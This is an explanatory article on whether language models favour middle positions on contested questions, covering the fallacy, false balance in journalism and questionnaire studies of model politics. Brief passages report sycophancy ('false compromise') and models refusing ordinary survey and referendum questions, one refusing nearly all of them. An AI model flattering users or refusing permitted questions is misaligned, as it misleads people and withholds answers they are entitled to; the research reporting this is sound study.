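# Golden mean bias: do language models favour the middle position on contested questions?

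## What golden mean bias is and how it differs from fair balance

Golden mean bias is a tendency to favour the middle of the available options when the evidence does not justify it. For example, a walker shows this bias if one friend guesses that the hut is two hours away, another guesses ten, and the walker packs for six without checking the map. AI assistants, which are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, could have the same bias. People ask them contested questions, on which informed people disagree about facts, values or both. An assistant with golden mean bias would steer users towards whichever position sounds moderate, and few would notice because moderate positions tend to sound reasonable.

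The US Congress spent part of 2026 on a question that shows the problem well: which clock time should the country keep all year? In July the House voted 308 to 117 for permanent daylight saving time, one hour ahead of standard time, as Fortune (2026) reported. By late October the Senate looked unlikely to act before the end of the year, according to PBS News' *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026). Suppose a user asks an assistant which setting would be best for people's health. Lara Weed, Jamie Zeitzer and other researchers modelled light exposure and its effects on the body clock, county by county. They estimated that permanent standard time would prevent some 300,000 strokes a year and leave 2.6 million fewer people obese, and that permanent daylight time would achieve about two-thirds as much, Stanford University (2025) reported.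 Zeitzer nonetheless complained in Semafor's *Debatable* that Congress was pushing a bill through without enough data. So the evidence leans towards standard time, and it is thin. The assistant might give any of four answers:

1. It declines to discuss the question.
2. It sets out the case for lighter mornings and the case for lighter evenings, and stops there.
3. It says that standard time is probably healthier, and adds that this rests largely on modelling and could easily change.
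4. It recommends setting the clocks half an hour ahead, as a sensible balance between the two camps.

Only the half-hour recommendation can be golden mean bias. The refusal may be unhelpful, but neither it nor the list of arguments takes a position, so neither can favour the middle one. The list may still show false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. This can happen when the strong case and the weak case get one paragraph each. The low-confidence verdict takes the position the evidence supports. Its hedging (the "probably" and the remark about modelling) shows how confident the verdict is without changing the recommendation of standard time.

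The half-hour answer changes the recommendation itself, but it could still be sound advice. Representative Greg Steube introduced a bill for this arrangement in 2026. Karin Johnson of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine said that half an hour would do less medical harm than a full hour and would still end the twice-yearly change, according to Nexstar's *‘Half-daylight saving time’ could become permanent under new bill* (2026). An assistant might recommend half an hour because it reasons that Congress will never pass standard time and that half an hour is the healthier of the two settings Congress might pass. Whether a middle answer is biased depends on why the assistant chose it, and a single answer seldom shows that.

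Hedging and moving to the middle are hard to tell apart when the answer to a question is itself a probability. An assistant that says 50% when the evidence supports 90% has done both. One such question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

On most other questions, researchers can roughly distinguish the kinds of answer. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized language models two opposing personas at once, such as buyer and seller, with no rule for which should win. Another model classified 45% of the responses as taking one side, 30% as compromising, 23% as setting out the two sides separately and 2% as refusing. The researchers also scored each response on a five-point scale from one persona to the other, and 35% of the compromises were off the midpoint. In the buyer and seller task, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. The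 models were handling conflicting instructions, not weighing evidence, so these percentages are a poor guide to how models answer contested questions. The labels are still useful for such questions, but an answer labelled a compromise can favour one side.

A model can also avoid a hard choice by inventing a compromise that nobody offered, such as "do it but feel bad about it". *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), lists this as a reasoning error called "false compromise".

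### The argument to moderation, and what Aristotle meant

Logicians call the underlying mistake the argument to moderation, or the middle ground fallacy: the inference that a position is correct because it lies between two others. Everything hangs on the "because". Plenty of correct positions lie between two others, and a person who reaches one by examining the reasons on each side has committed no fallacy. William Hazlitt was already making fun of the inference in 1816, in an essay that Palomar College's *False Compromise* quotes, with a critic who believes that "truth lies in the middle, between the extremes of right and wrong". An entry on moderation from CNRS, the French national research centre, describes a political version, in which a speaker points out that the far left and the far right both attack a policy and concludes that the policy must be good. (They may both have spotted the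 same mistake.)

Fair balance, unlike golden mean bias, means giving each position the weight that its evidence and arguments justify. On a factual question, one position may deserve nine times the weight of the other. Where people disagree over values, evidence alone cannot determine the weights, and what counts as fair depends on which of several competing definitions of neutrality one uses.

The fallacy takes its popular name from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which describes virtue as a mean between excess and deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. Aristotle did not commit the fallacy himself, because he distinguished two senses of "intermediate". The arithmetical intermediate between ten and two is six for everybody, while the intermediate "relatively to us" varies with the person. If ten pounds of food are too much for someone and two pounds too little, the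 trainer should not necessarily order six, which would be too little for Milo, the champion wrestler, and too much for a beginner. He also says that some acts, such as theft and murder, have no mean.

Aristotle's mean is the response that fits the case, and that response can be extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* gives the example of anger, which should be proportionate to the wrong and so should sometimes be great. It also discusses a juror, who has no halfway verdict between guilty and not guilty. The juror can still aim at a mean when weighing the evidence, by being neither too credulous nor too suspicious, and may then reach either verdict.

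### When the middle is right and when it is wrong

Averaging works when the estimates are independent, measure the same quantity and are about equally good. Suppose two surveyors measure a hill, and each is as likely to err upwards as downwards. If each measurement has a variance (average squared error) of 1, their average has a variance of 1/2, because the errors partly cancel. But if the second surveyor's variance is 4, the midpoint has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the first measurement alone, so splitting the difference between a good source and a poor one can reduce accuracy. The best weights in this case are 4/5 and 1/5, which bring the variance down to 0.8.

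A forecaster who wants to minimise expected squared error also has reason to give intermediate answers. If the true value is equally likely to be 0 or 100, an answer of 50 has an expected squared error of 2,500, while an answer of 0 has one of 5,000. If the evidence favours 100 by nine to one, the best answer is 90, with an expected squared error of 900, compared with 2,500 for an answer of 50. The probability-weighted average minimises the expected squared error, and it equals the midpoint of the options only when the evidence is evenly split. The result also depends on answers getting credit for being close. If only the exact value counts, any answer between 0 and 100, including 90, is certain to fail, so the forecaster should choose the more likely value, 100.

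Bargaining gives a third justification for the middle position, one that doesn't depend on whether that position is true. Two parties with opposed interests and comparable claims may do well to meet halfway, since each gets something and the dispute ends. Steube's half-hour bill makes sense as a bargain of this kind, and IBTimes UK's *Daylight Saving Time Could Become Permanent After House Committee Votes 48-1* (2026) describes it as a compromise between the two camps. An assistant that recommends the bill for this reason should say so, and not present it as a finding about health.

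The middle position fails when one side is simply correct. Smoking causes lung cancer, and a position halfway between that finding and a tobacco company's denial is less accurate than the finding. The middle also fails when the thing in dispute can't be divided. CNRS gives the example of King Solomon, who offered to cut a baby in two for the women who both claimed it. Even when two policies can be mixed, the effects of the mixture need not lie between theirs. The present American clock system is a compromise of sorts, with part of the year on each time, and the Stanford researchers found it worse for health than either permanent setting. Only 12% of American adults favoured it in an AP-NORC poll cited by Fortune (2026).

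The midpoint also misleads when someone exaggerates a position to move it. If a seller wants 100 for a bicycle, a buyer offers 60, and a mediator always splits the difference, the seller gets only 80 by asking for 100 but gets 100 by asking for 140. Politicians and lobbyists can shift the answers of an assistant with golden mean bias in the same way, by publishing positions more extreme than the ones they hold.

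### A test that shifts the options

Since one answer rarely gives the bias away, the natural thing is to change the options, leave the evidence alone and see whether the answer moves. The following test is this reference's own illustration, not an established instrument. Let

answer = (1 − b)e + bm

where e is the answer that the evidence supports, m is the midpoint of the options offered, and b is the bias, from 0 (the options make no difference) to 1 (the assistant always picks the midpoint). Say a town asks what percentage of its road budget should go to repairs, and the evidence supports 30. One version of the question offers a range from 20 to 60, with its midpoint at 40. Another offers 20 to 100, with its midpoint at 60. An assistant with b = 0.5 answers 35 to the first version and 45 to the second. The midpoint moved by 20 and the answer by 10, so b = 10/20. An unbiased assistant would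 say 30 both times.

The subtraction removes e, so the tester can measure b without knowing the right answer, which is what people disagree about on contested questions. A single answer of 35 could come from a biased assistant whose evidence supports 30 or from an unbiased one whose evidence supports 35. A tester should also widen the range evenly, say from 20–60 to 0–80. This leaves the midpoint at 40, so an assistant drawn to the midpoint will give the same answer, while one drawn to the highest number will give a higher one.

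Behavioural economists use a formula of the same shape for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In Bokati, Krenovich and Le's *How to Explain the Anchoring Formula in Behavioral Economics*, the price a customer will pay is (1 − α) times the price the customer had in mind plus α times the asking price. The weight α, called the anchoring index, is 0.48 for ordinary house buyers, 0.41 for estate agents and 0.30 for charity donations. To choose anchors in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, then set a low and a high anchor at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Someone testing assistants could use the same method, first asking the question without any options.

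Work on anchoring in language models also shows how the test could mislead. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions. On invented quantities, about which the model could know nothing, it ran from 0.90 to 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the anchor was the only information in the prompt. Options can also carry information. A user who offers a range of 20 to 100 may know something about road budgets, and an assistant that adjusts its answer accordingly is using evidence. In the formula, e itself has changed. The test isolates bias only if the options carry no information, for instance because the tester drew them at random and the prompt says so.

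When the options are separate choices rather than points on a scale, a tester can add an extreme option and check whether the middle one becomes more popular. Economists call the human version the compromise effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines as the tendency for a middle alternative to become the most common choice when it sits between two more extreme ones. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a medium one. When a second group could also choose an expensive camera, about half took the medium one, and the rest divided between the cheap and the expensive. Adding the expensive camera made the medium one about twice as popular as the cheap one.

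### Three middles that studies confuse

The m in the formula is the middle of the options offered. Studies of political bias often measure distance from a different middle, either the centre of public or party opinion or the average of expert views. On the clock question all three differ, so an assistant could be at one and well away from the other two. Between standard time and a full hour ahead, the middle of the options is half an hour ahead. The House majority voted for the full hour, but the alternative was the existing system, so the vote does not show what members think of permanent standard time. Zeitzer told Semafor that colleagues in sleep research had been insisting on standard time.

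Many questionnaires have a middle option between "agree" and "disagree", and *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reviews research on what people mean when they choose it. Some hold a moderate view, some have not made up their minds, and some would rather not say. A model's choice of the middle option is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect a moderate position, hedging, or something close to a refusal.

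A model can also end up near the centre of party opinion without favouring centrist positions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum proposals to several models and found that Grok and Mistral voted No at similar rates on progressive and conservative proposals. On a left-right scale, those votes would largely cancel out and place the model near the centre. But the pattern fits status quo bias, which means favouring an arrangement because it already exists.

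Of these middles, only the average of expert views is generally evidence for the right answer, for the same reason that averaging the two surveyors' results worked. It is weaker evidence when the experts have all read the same few papers, because their errors are then no longer independent, and it is not evidence when the dispute is about values. An assistant that follows expert opinion to a moderate conclusion has done nothing wrong, but a study that scores every moderate conclusion as golden mean bias will count it as a failure.

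### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next piece. The resulting model can continue almost any document in the style of the people who write such documents, including partisans, scientists and newspaper columnists calling for compromise, so it has no settled way of answering a question.

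Preference training is one possible source of golden mean bias. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and raters, who may be people or other AI models, choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The wider the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns any patterns in the raters' choices, including ones that nobody intended. If raters tend to pick answers that sound balanced without checking whether the evidence is balanced, those answers will score well on every question, including those where one side is right.

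## False balance in journalism: what the studies found

Long before AI assistants existed, many reporters covered contested questions by quoting both sides and giving them about the same space. Researchers have since measured how often this practice led to false balance and how it affected readers. Readers of a balanced article may place the truth halfway between the two sides, even though the article recommends no middle position.

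### Why reporters adopted balance

Balance protects reporters from criticism. In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico* (the Spanish translation of her 1972 essay), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman describes reporters who work to deadlines, risk libel suits and expect reprimands from their superiors. They defend themselves by claiming that their work is objective. When someone complains that a reporter picked the wrong facts, the reporter can appeal only to news judgement, which the critic may think poor. It is easier to point to a procedure, such as quoting other people instead of giving an opinion, which is why Tuchman calls objectivity a "strategic ritual".

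*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes Dunwoody and Peters, who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks" because a typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check the claims. For example, if a factory owner says that a river is clean and a chemist says that it is poisoned, a reporter may not be able to test the water before the deadline. Quoting both people is quick, and neither can complain of being left out.

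### How often it happened

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff tested the idea on climate change. They searched four leading American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for news articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002, left out opinion pieces, and read every sixth article, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. The Boykoffs sorted them into four categories:

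- 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural fluctuations explain everything.
- 35% gave both views but emphasised the human contribution.
- 6% gave both views but emphasised the doubts.
- 6% gave only the view that humans contribute.

The Boykoffs judged coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and the 35% came closest to the science in those reports. Coverage had mostly followed the scientists in 1988 and 1989. Balanced coverage became dominant in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of sceptics became prominent. Some of the scepticism was organised. A plan by industry opponents of climate action, leaked in 1998, proposed a media budget of $600,000 and, as one measure of success, the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate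 science. If reporters give equal space to whoever disagrees, a group can get coverage for its views by funding people to disagree.

The Boykoffs also looked at 367 articles on what to do about warming and classed 78% as balanced between urgent, mandatory measures and cautious, voluntary ones. They called this biased too, because scientists had urged immediate and mandatory action. This part of the study is much weaker. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts the finding on causes, objects that the study doesn't separate what the science says from what ought to be done. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. Whether governments should force companies to emit less also depends on what that costs and who should pay, and people can disagree about this without denying any science.

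So only the 53% is good evidence of false balance, and even that evidence is weaker for the earlier articles. The Boykoffs write that the IPCC became more confident over the period, so a balanced article from 1990 was less misleading than one from 2002.

Maxwell Boykoff later helped repeat the count on a larger scale. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) sampled 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, 2,662 remained after the researchers removed articles that did not bear on the causes of climate change. Among the remaining articles, 90% represented the human contribution accurately, 6% were falsely balanced and 4% dismissed it.

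The fall from 53% to 6% somewhat overstates the change, because the later study included letters and editorials, covered mostly different newspapers, and counted as accurate some articles that took human-caused warming for granted, such as a report on a senator's plan to cap emissions. But the New York Times and the Washington Post appear in both studies, and in the later one only 7% of the Times's pieces and 4% of the Post's were falsely balanced. Differences in method therefore probably don't explain most of the fall.

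Accuracy also varied with events and between newspapers. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after the hacking of climate scientists' emails at the University of East Anglia, and highest in 2015, at 96%. Canada's National Post had the lowest accuracy of any paper, at 71%, mainly because 20% of its articles dismissed the human contribution, while 9% were falsely balanced. McAllister and colleagues complain that other researchers keep citing the 2004 study as evidence about the present. They also summarise work by Brüggemann and Engesser, who found that reporters still quoted contrarians but had begun to add context that dismissed their views.

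News coverage of vaccines had a similar history. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Christopher Clarke classed 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles on the claim from 1998 to 2006 as "balanced", according to The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013). But he counted an article as balanced if it mentioned both positions or neither, so the share that set one side against the other was probably lower. A more recent review, *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, uses examples rather than a count to argue that reporters repeated the mistake in September 2025, when they presented the US president's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid sides.

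### What balanced articles do to readers

Counting articles cannot show whether readers were misled. The Boykoffs believed that balanced coverage had helped separate public opinion from scientific opinion. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) replied that surveys had repeatedly found Americans accepting the scientific consensus. Experiments can test the effect on readers more directly, because researchers choose what each participant reads.

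Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only the claims against, one gave only the claims for, and one was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

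Effects of this kind are modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) expected an effect of d = 0.34, based on earlier research on false balance, when they planned the experiments in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ. If doubts follow a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.34 means that the average reader of a balanced article has more doubts than about 63% of the people who did not read it.

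Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found a slightly smaller effect for climate change. They showed some of their 714 American participants a mock news article in which mainstream scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The average estimate was 63.5% among those who read the article and 68.9% in a control group that did not, a d of about 0.24. The true figure is around 97%. The article did not significantly change participants' own beliefs about the climate.

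One balanced article lowered the estimate by about five points, while the control group's estimate was already about 28 points too low. This suggests how Inkstain and the Boykoffs could both be partly right, since people can accept that the climate is warming and still underestimate how far scientists agree about the cause. Years of balanced articles might have a much larger effect than one, but an experiment with a single article cannot measure that.

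### Does stating the consensus remove the effect?

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter describes both positions and says which one most experts hold and why. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science coverage, quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who said balance means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". Wikipedia asks its editors to do something similar, which it calls due weight.

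Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, ran three experiments on climate change and found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when a mainstream view appeared alongside them, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Reminding readers of the consensus reduced the weight they gave to the deniers, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022). An earlier study, *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016), found that such reminders reduced the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

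More strikingly, Cook and colleagues found that participants who read about the 97% agreement before the balanced article gave an average estimate of 86.1%, compared with 68.9% in the control group. But the experiment can't show whether reading about the agreement first fully prevented the article's harm, because no group read about the 97% without then seeing the balanced article. Such a group might also have averaged 86%, or it might have averaged 95%, which would mean the article still did harm.

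Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, made the missing comparison by showing all participants exactly how many experts held each view, but giving only some of them a comment from each side as well. In one experiment, about 400 Americans each saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on a single statement. The panel largely agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, with 93% agreeing, 5% uncertain and 2% disagreeing. It was split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing, 27% uncertain and 36% disagreeing.

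Reading the two comments made people see less agreement among economists on statements where economists largely agreed, but had little effect on statements where they were divided. Showing the figures before or after the comments made no difference. The effect was small, with a partial η² of 0.028, or roughly 3% of the variation in the ratings. Koehler had found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants who saw the best and worst review of each film, as well as the full count of good and bad ones, were less able to tell films that critics liked from films that divided them. The effect size (d) was 0.29 and 0.35 in two experiments, and 0.59 in a third that had participants rate each review to make them pay attention.

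Answers to one of Koehler's questions show that readers were wrong to change their minds. He asked how likely it was that two economists drawn at random from the panel would share an opinion. For the carbon tax, the answer can be calculated from the figures on the screen as 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. The comments came from economists already included in those figures, so they gave no reason to change the answer. Yet even on this question, people who read the comments distinguished less sharply between issues on which the economists agreed and issues on which they were divided.

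Stating the consensus therefore reduces the effect of false balance without removing it. Koehler suggests several reasons. One, which bears directly on golden mean bias, is that two opposed comments may lead readers to divide the possibilities into two and drift towards an equal split, even when they can see the true proportions. Another is that readers fail to allow for the dissenter having been chosen for dissenting. Koehler did not test which explanation is correct.

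Showing the weight of evidence through the number of guests on each side works less well than stating it explicitly. Schmid and colleagues showed 887 students a mock television discussion about a vaccine against an invented disease. In some versions three advocates of the vaccine faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one. The researchers found no convincing evidence that outnumbering the deniers helped, even when all the guests spoke. A short warning about false balance before the programme did reduce the deniers' influence on students' intentions to get vaccinated, in both experiments that included it.

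People may also learn what experts think without changing their own opinions. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critique of campaigns that publicise the scientific consensus, cites one study in which consensus messages had no effect on support for climate policies and another in which they did not change beliefs about climate change. An honest account of expert opinion is still worth giving, though it may correct only people's beliefs about what experts think.

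### The BBC's rule

The BBC has tried to write rules that let programmes give views unequal weight. Its editorial guidelines require "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, so they do not demand equal time for every view. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, published a review of its science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought programme makers sometimes applied the rule too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention. Koehler recounts that the BBC began to hold workshops on the problem, and that in 2014 the Trust stressed the importance of finding out "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making it clear to audiences.

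Programme makers still found the rule hard to apply. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, a philosophy paper, describes repeated criticism of the BBC for insisting on balance on every subject, most notoriously climate change. The rule allows views to be given unequal weight, but somebody has to decide how much each one gets, usually in a hurry, and equal time remains the easiest choice to defend.

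### What can go wrong when editors weigh the evidence

Critics of weight-of-evidence reporting worry about who decides where the weight of evidence lies. Roger Pielke, in *Climate journalism is broken*, argues that the Boykoffs' thesis succeeded too well, and that climate reporters now quote only people who agree with their preferred account. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, called the 2004 study a case for censorship. The institute had a stake in the matter, since the Boykoffs had named it among the industry lobby groups that influenced US climate policy, but this doesn't invalidate the concern.

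An editor can misjudge what experts think. Koehler had exact figures because the University of Chicago polls a panel of economists every month, but most subjects have no such poll. A reporter who writes that "most experts agree" may be generalising from the four they reached. The editor also has to decide who counts as an expert, and a survey of everyone with a science degree can give a very different answer from a survey of specialists.

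The experts can be wrong as well. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren blamed a bacterium, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. A newspaper that left out minority views would have kept their idea from its readers, and one that gave every minority equal space would have lost it among dozens of bad ideas. A weight-of-evidence article would have said that most specialists were unconvinced and then explained what the two had found. The possibility of expert error is therefore a strong reason to include minority views, but a much weaker reason to avoid saying how few experts hold them. However, the number of experts on each side only summarises the evidence, and does so poorly when few of them have examined a new finding. An article that gives the number without the reasons will mislead readers in those cases.

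The third danger is treating a dispute about values as though experts had settled it. In Koehler's study, 86% of the economists agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare. One dissenter replied that efficiency is not the same as welfare and that some people would lose. That is partly a claim about whose losses matter, which economists can't settle by voting. Koehler also asked participants whether the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On questions where agreement was high, those who read the comments were less inclined to say so. He treats this as another distortion, but on the taxi question, a reader might have become more cautious because the dissenter had a point.

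### What carries over to assistants

Like a newspaper, an assistant that gives two sides equal space will probably lead people to underestimate expert agreement, and researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI answers. The people who build assistants, like reporters, have reason to favour balance, because an answer that takes no side is hard to complain about. The journalism experiments suggest that giving the strong case five paragraphs and the weak case one may do as little good as inviting five advocates and one denier. The assistant should say outright which position the evidence favours, and how strongly.

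In other ways an assistant is better placed than a reporter, because it does not have to rely on two phone calls made before a deadline. It can state the proportions on each side when a good survey exists, say when none exists, and separate the factual part of a question from the part about values. Users can then ask why the minority disagrees, or whether its members work in the field. Koehler's participants could not ask questions, so his results do not show whether a conversation would remove the distortion that remained after they had seen the figures.

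A widely used model's bad habits also spread further than an editor's, which affected one newspaper. A Canadian who distrusted the National Post's climate coverage could buy the Toronto Star, which McAllister and colleagues rated 97% accurate, and anyone who read both would have noticed the contrast. The model answers a very large number of people, on every subject they ask about, and few of them will compare its answer with another model's. A mistake about the expert consensus would spread just as far, so a developer who corrects false balance by training a model to side firmly with the experts needs to be right about what the experts think.

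## Questionnaires and forced choices: where models land

Most research on the politics of language models uses forced-choice tests. Researchers take questions written for voters or politicians, have a model pick from fixed answers, and convert its picks into a position on a political scale. The method is cheap and allows direct comparison with people. However, a model can score in the middle of the scale without favouring moderate answers.

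### How answers become a position

Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, has a typical questionnaire. One question is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the possible answers are yes, rather yes, rather no and no. For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler put the 75 Smartvote questions to language models, scored the answers 100, 75, 25 and 0, and compared them with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The agreement between a model and a party is

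agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² / 100²)

with the average taken over the party's members and the questions. If the model answers yes and a member answers rather yes, the difference is 25 and their agreement on that question is about 94. If one answers yes and the other no, it is 0.

Models sometimes refuse or give an unusable reply. Barmettler recorded these missing answers as 50, the midpoint of a scale on which no real answer scores 50. A 50 has an agreement of 75 with a member whether that member said yes or no. A model that refused every question would therefore agree fairly well with every party and look like a centrist without expressing a view. To guard against this, Barmettler dropped four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and checked that the main result held when missing answers were filled in other ways.

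The 66 remaining models all fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. Their agreement scores were generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens, both on the left. But when Barmettler mapped the same answers, placing members with similar answers close together, the average model was nearest to the Green Liberals and The Centre, two parties in the middle.

### How the format creates a middle position or hides one

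Some tests rule out neutral answers. One question template in *MillStone* (2025) ends with "No neutral responses allowed". Small changes in the task can have almost the same effect. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used models as judges on questions without an agreed answer. When Meta's Llama 70B compared two answers, fewer than 1% of its verdicts were neutral on each of six sets of questions. When it rated one answer at a time, 29% to 40% were neutral.

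Yes-or-no questions can make a model appear to hold a middle position when it doesn't. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes an example from research at University College London. In one dilemma, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. The four models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, tended to answer "no" to both kinds of question. A tester who averages the two answers to cancel out the effect of the wording will record such a model as undecided.

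Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, worked out how to separate a model's opinion from its habits. Let p₁ be the probability that the model supports an action when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₂ the probability when "no" is. Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

and both run from −1 to 1. A model that always says "no" has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its thinking mode off, came close to this, with a bias of −0.91 across 18 moral dilemmas. Huang attributed −0.70 of that to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever option came last. With a bias that large, the formulas allow an average stance of at most 0.09 in either direction. Yet when the same model rated the actions on numerical scales, its ratings ranged from firm support to firm rejection. It had clear opinions, and the yes-or-no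 format turned them into neutrality.

Reversing the question does not always expose the problem either. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias on the yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative answer when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The most promising remedy was to drop the fixed answers, let models write their decisions in their own words, and have a second model record them. Two families of recording models agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions correlated well with the numerical ratings (median 0.87).

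A model can appear perfectly centrist just because of the order of the options. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave policy proposals to the base version of Mistral Nemo, which had not been trained to act as an assistant. For every proposal, it chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first, so its average over the two orders was exactly in the middle. The researchers noticed this and excluded the model.

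Critics have made similar complaints about the Political Compass, a popular online test that many studies have given to models. Barmettler summarises two. Röttger and colleagues compared its results to a "spinning arrow" because they changed with the prompt, and Faulborn and colleagues found that it exaggerates political bias compared with measures based on political theory. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) adds that direct questions about a model's opinions are unnatural, so the answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. However, Barmettler also reports that Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in test results and the phrasing less than 2%, which would make comparisons between models fairly trustworthy. But such comparisons can show that one model is left of another without showing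 whether either favours the middle.

### When models can choose a neutral answer

A simple test for golden mean bias is to offer models a neutral option and count how often they choose it. The results vary widely. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), an average of 84% of answers to general questions were neutral in most categories, but the models' preferences shifted when the researchers made the questions concrete.

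Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, found the opposite. Nikolaev collected policy disputes that divide people within the same political camp and that democracies have settled differently. For instance, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations while France still runs its own, and sex work is legal and regulated in Germany while Sweden criminalises buying it. Models placed themselves on a five-point scale between two stances, with the midpoint meaning indifference. Nikolaev presented the stances in both orders. Both large and small models rarely chose the midpoint. They often gave incoherent answers, and when they took a stance they tended to agree with one another.

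This is evidence against a strong pull towards the middle, at least when the middle means indifference. It also shows why counting the neutral answers is better than averaging all of them. If a model strongly favours nuclear power when that stance comes first and strongly opposes it when it comes second, its average is the midpoint even though it never chose the midpoint.

*Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 20 topics, offering both a neutral option and a "refused" option. Each model's score measured its distance from neutral, with a strong answer counting as 1, a mild one as 0.5, and a neutral answer or a refusal as 0. Scores ranged from 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 0.79 for Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. DeepSeek's, for example, went from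 0.51 to 0.65. Asking models to reason before answering raised GPT-4o's score from 0.45 to 0.64 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.79 to 0.69.

Because refusals count as zero, a low score may reflect either neutral answers or refusals. Kour and colleagues did separate the two when they measured how reliably a model repeats its answers. The models tested are also old, so the figures are more useful for showing how much models can differ than for describing current assistants.

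### The Swiss referendums

Models' answers to general questions may not reliably predict their decisions on actual policies, which have costs and opponents. Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year, after receiving an official booklet about each one. Barmettler gave nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the booklets for 48 of the votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. The main comparison used the short German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer for 98% of these, which left eight models.

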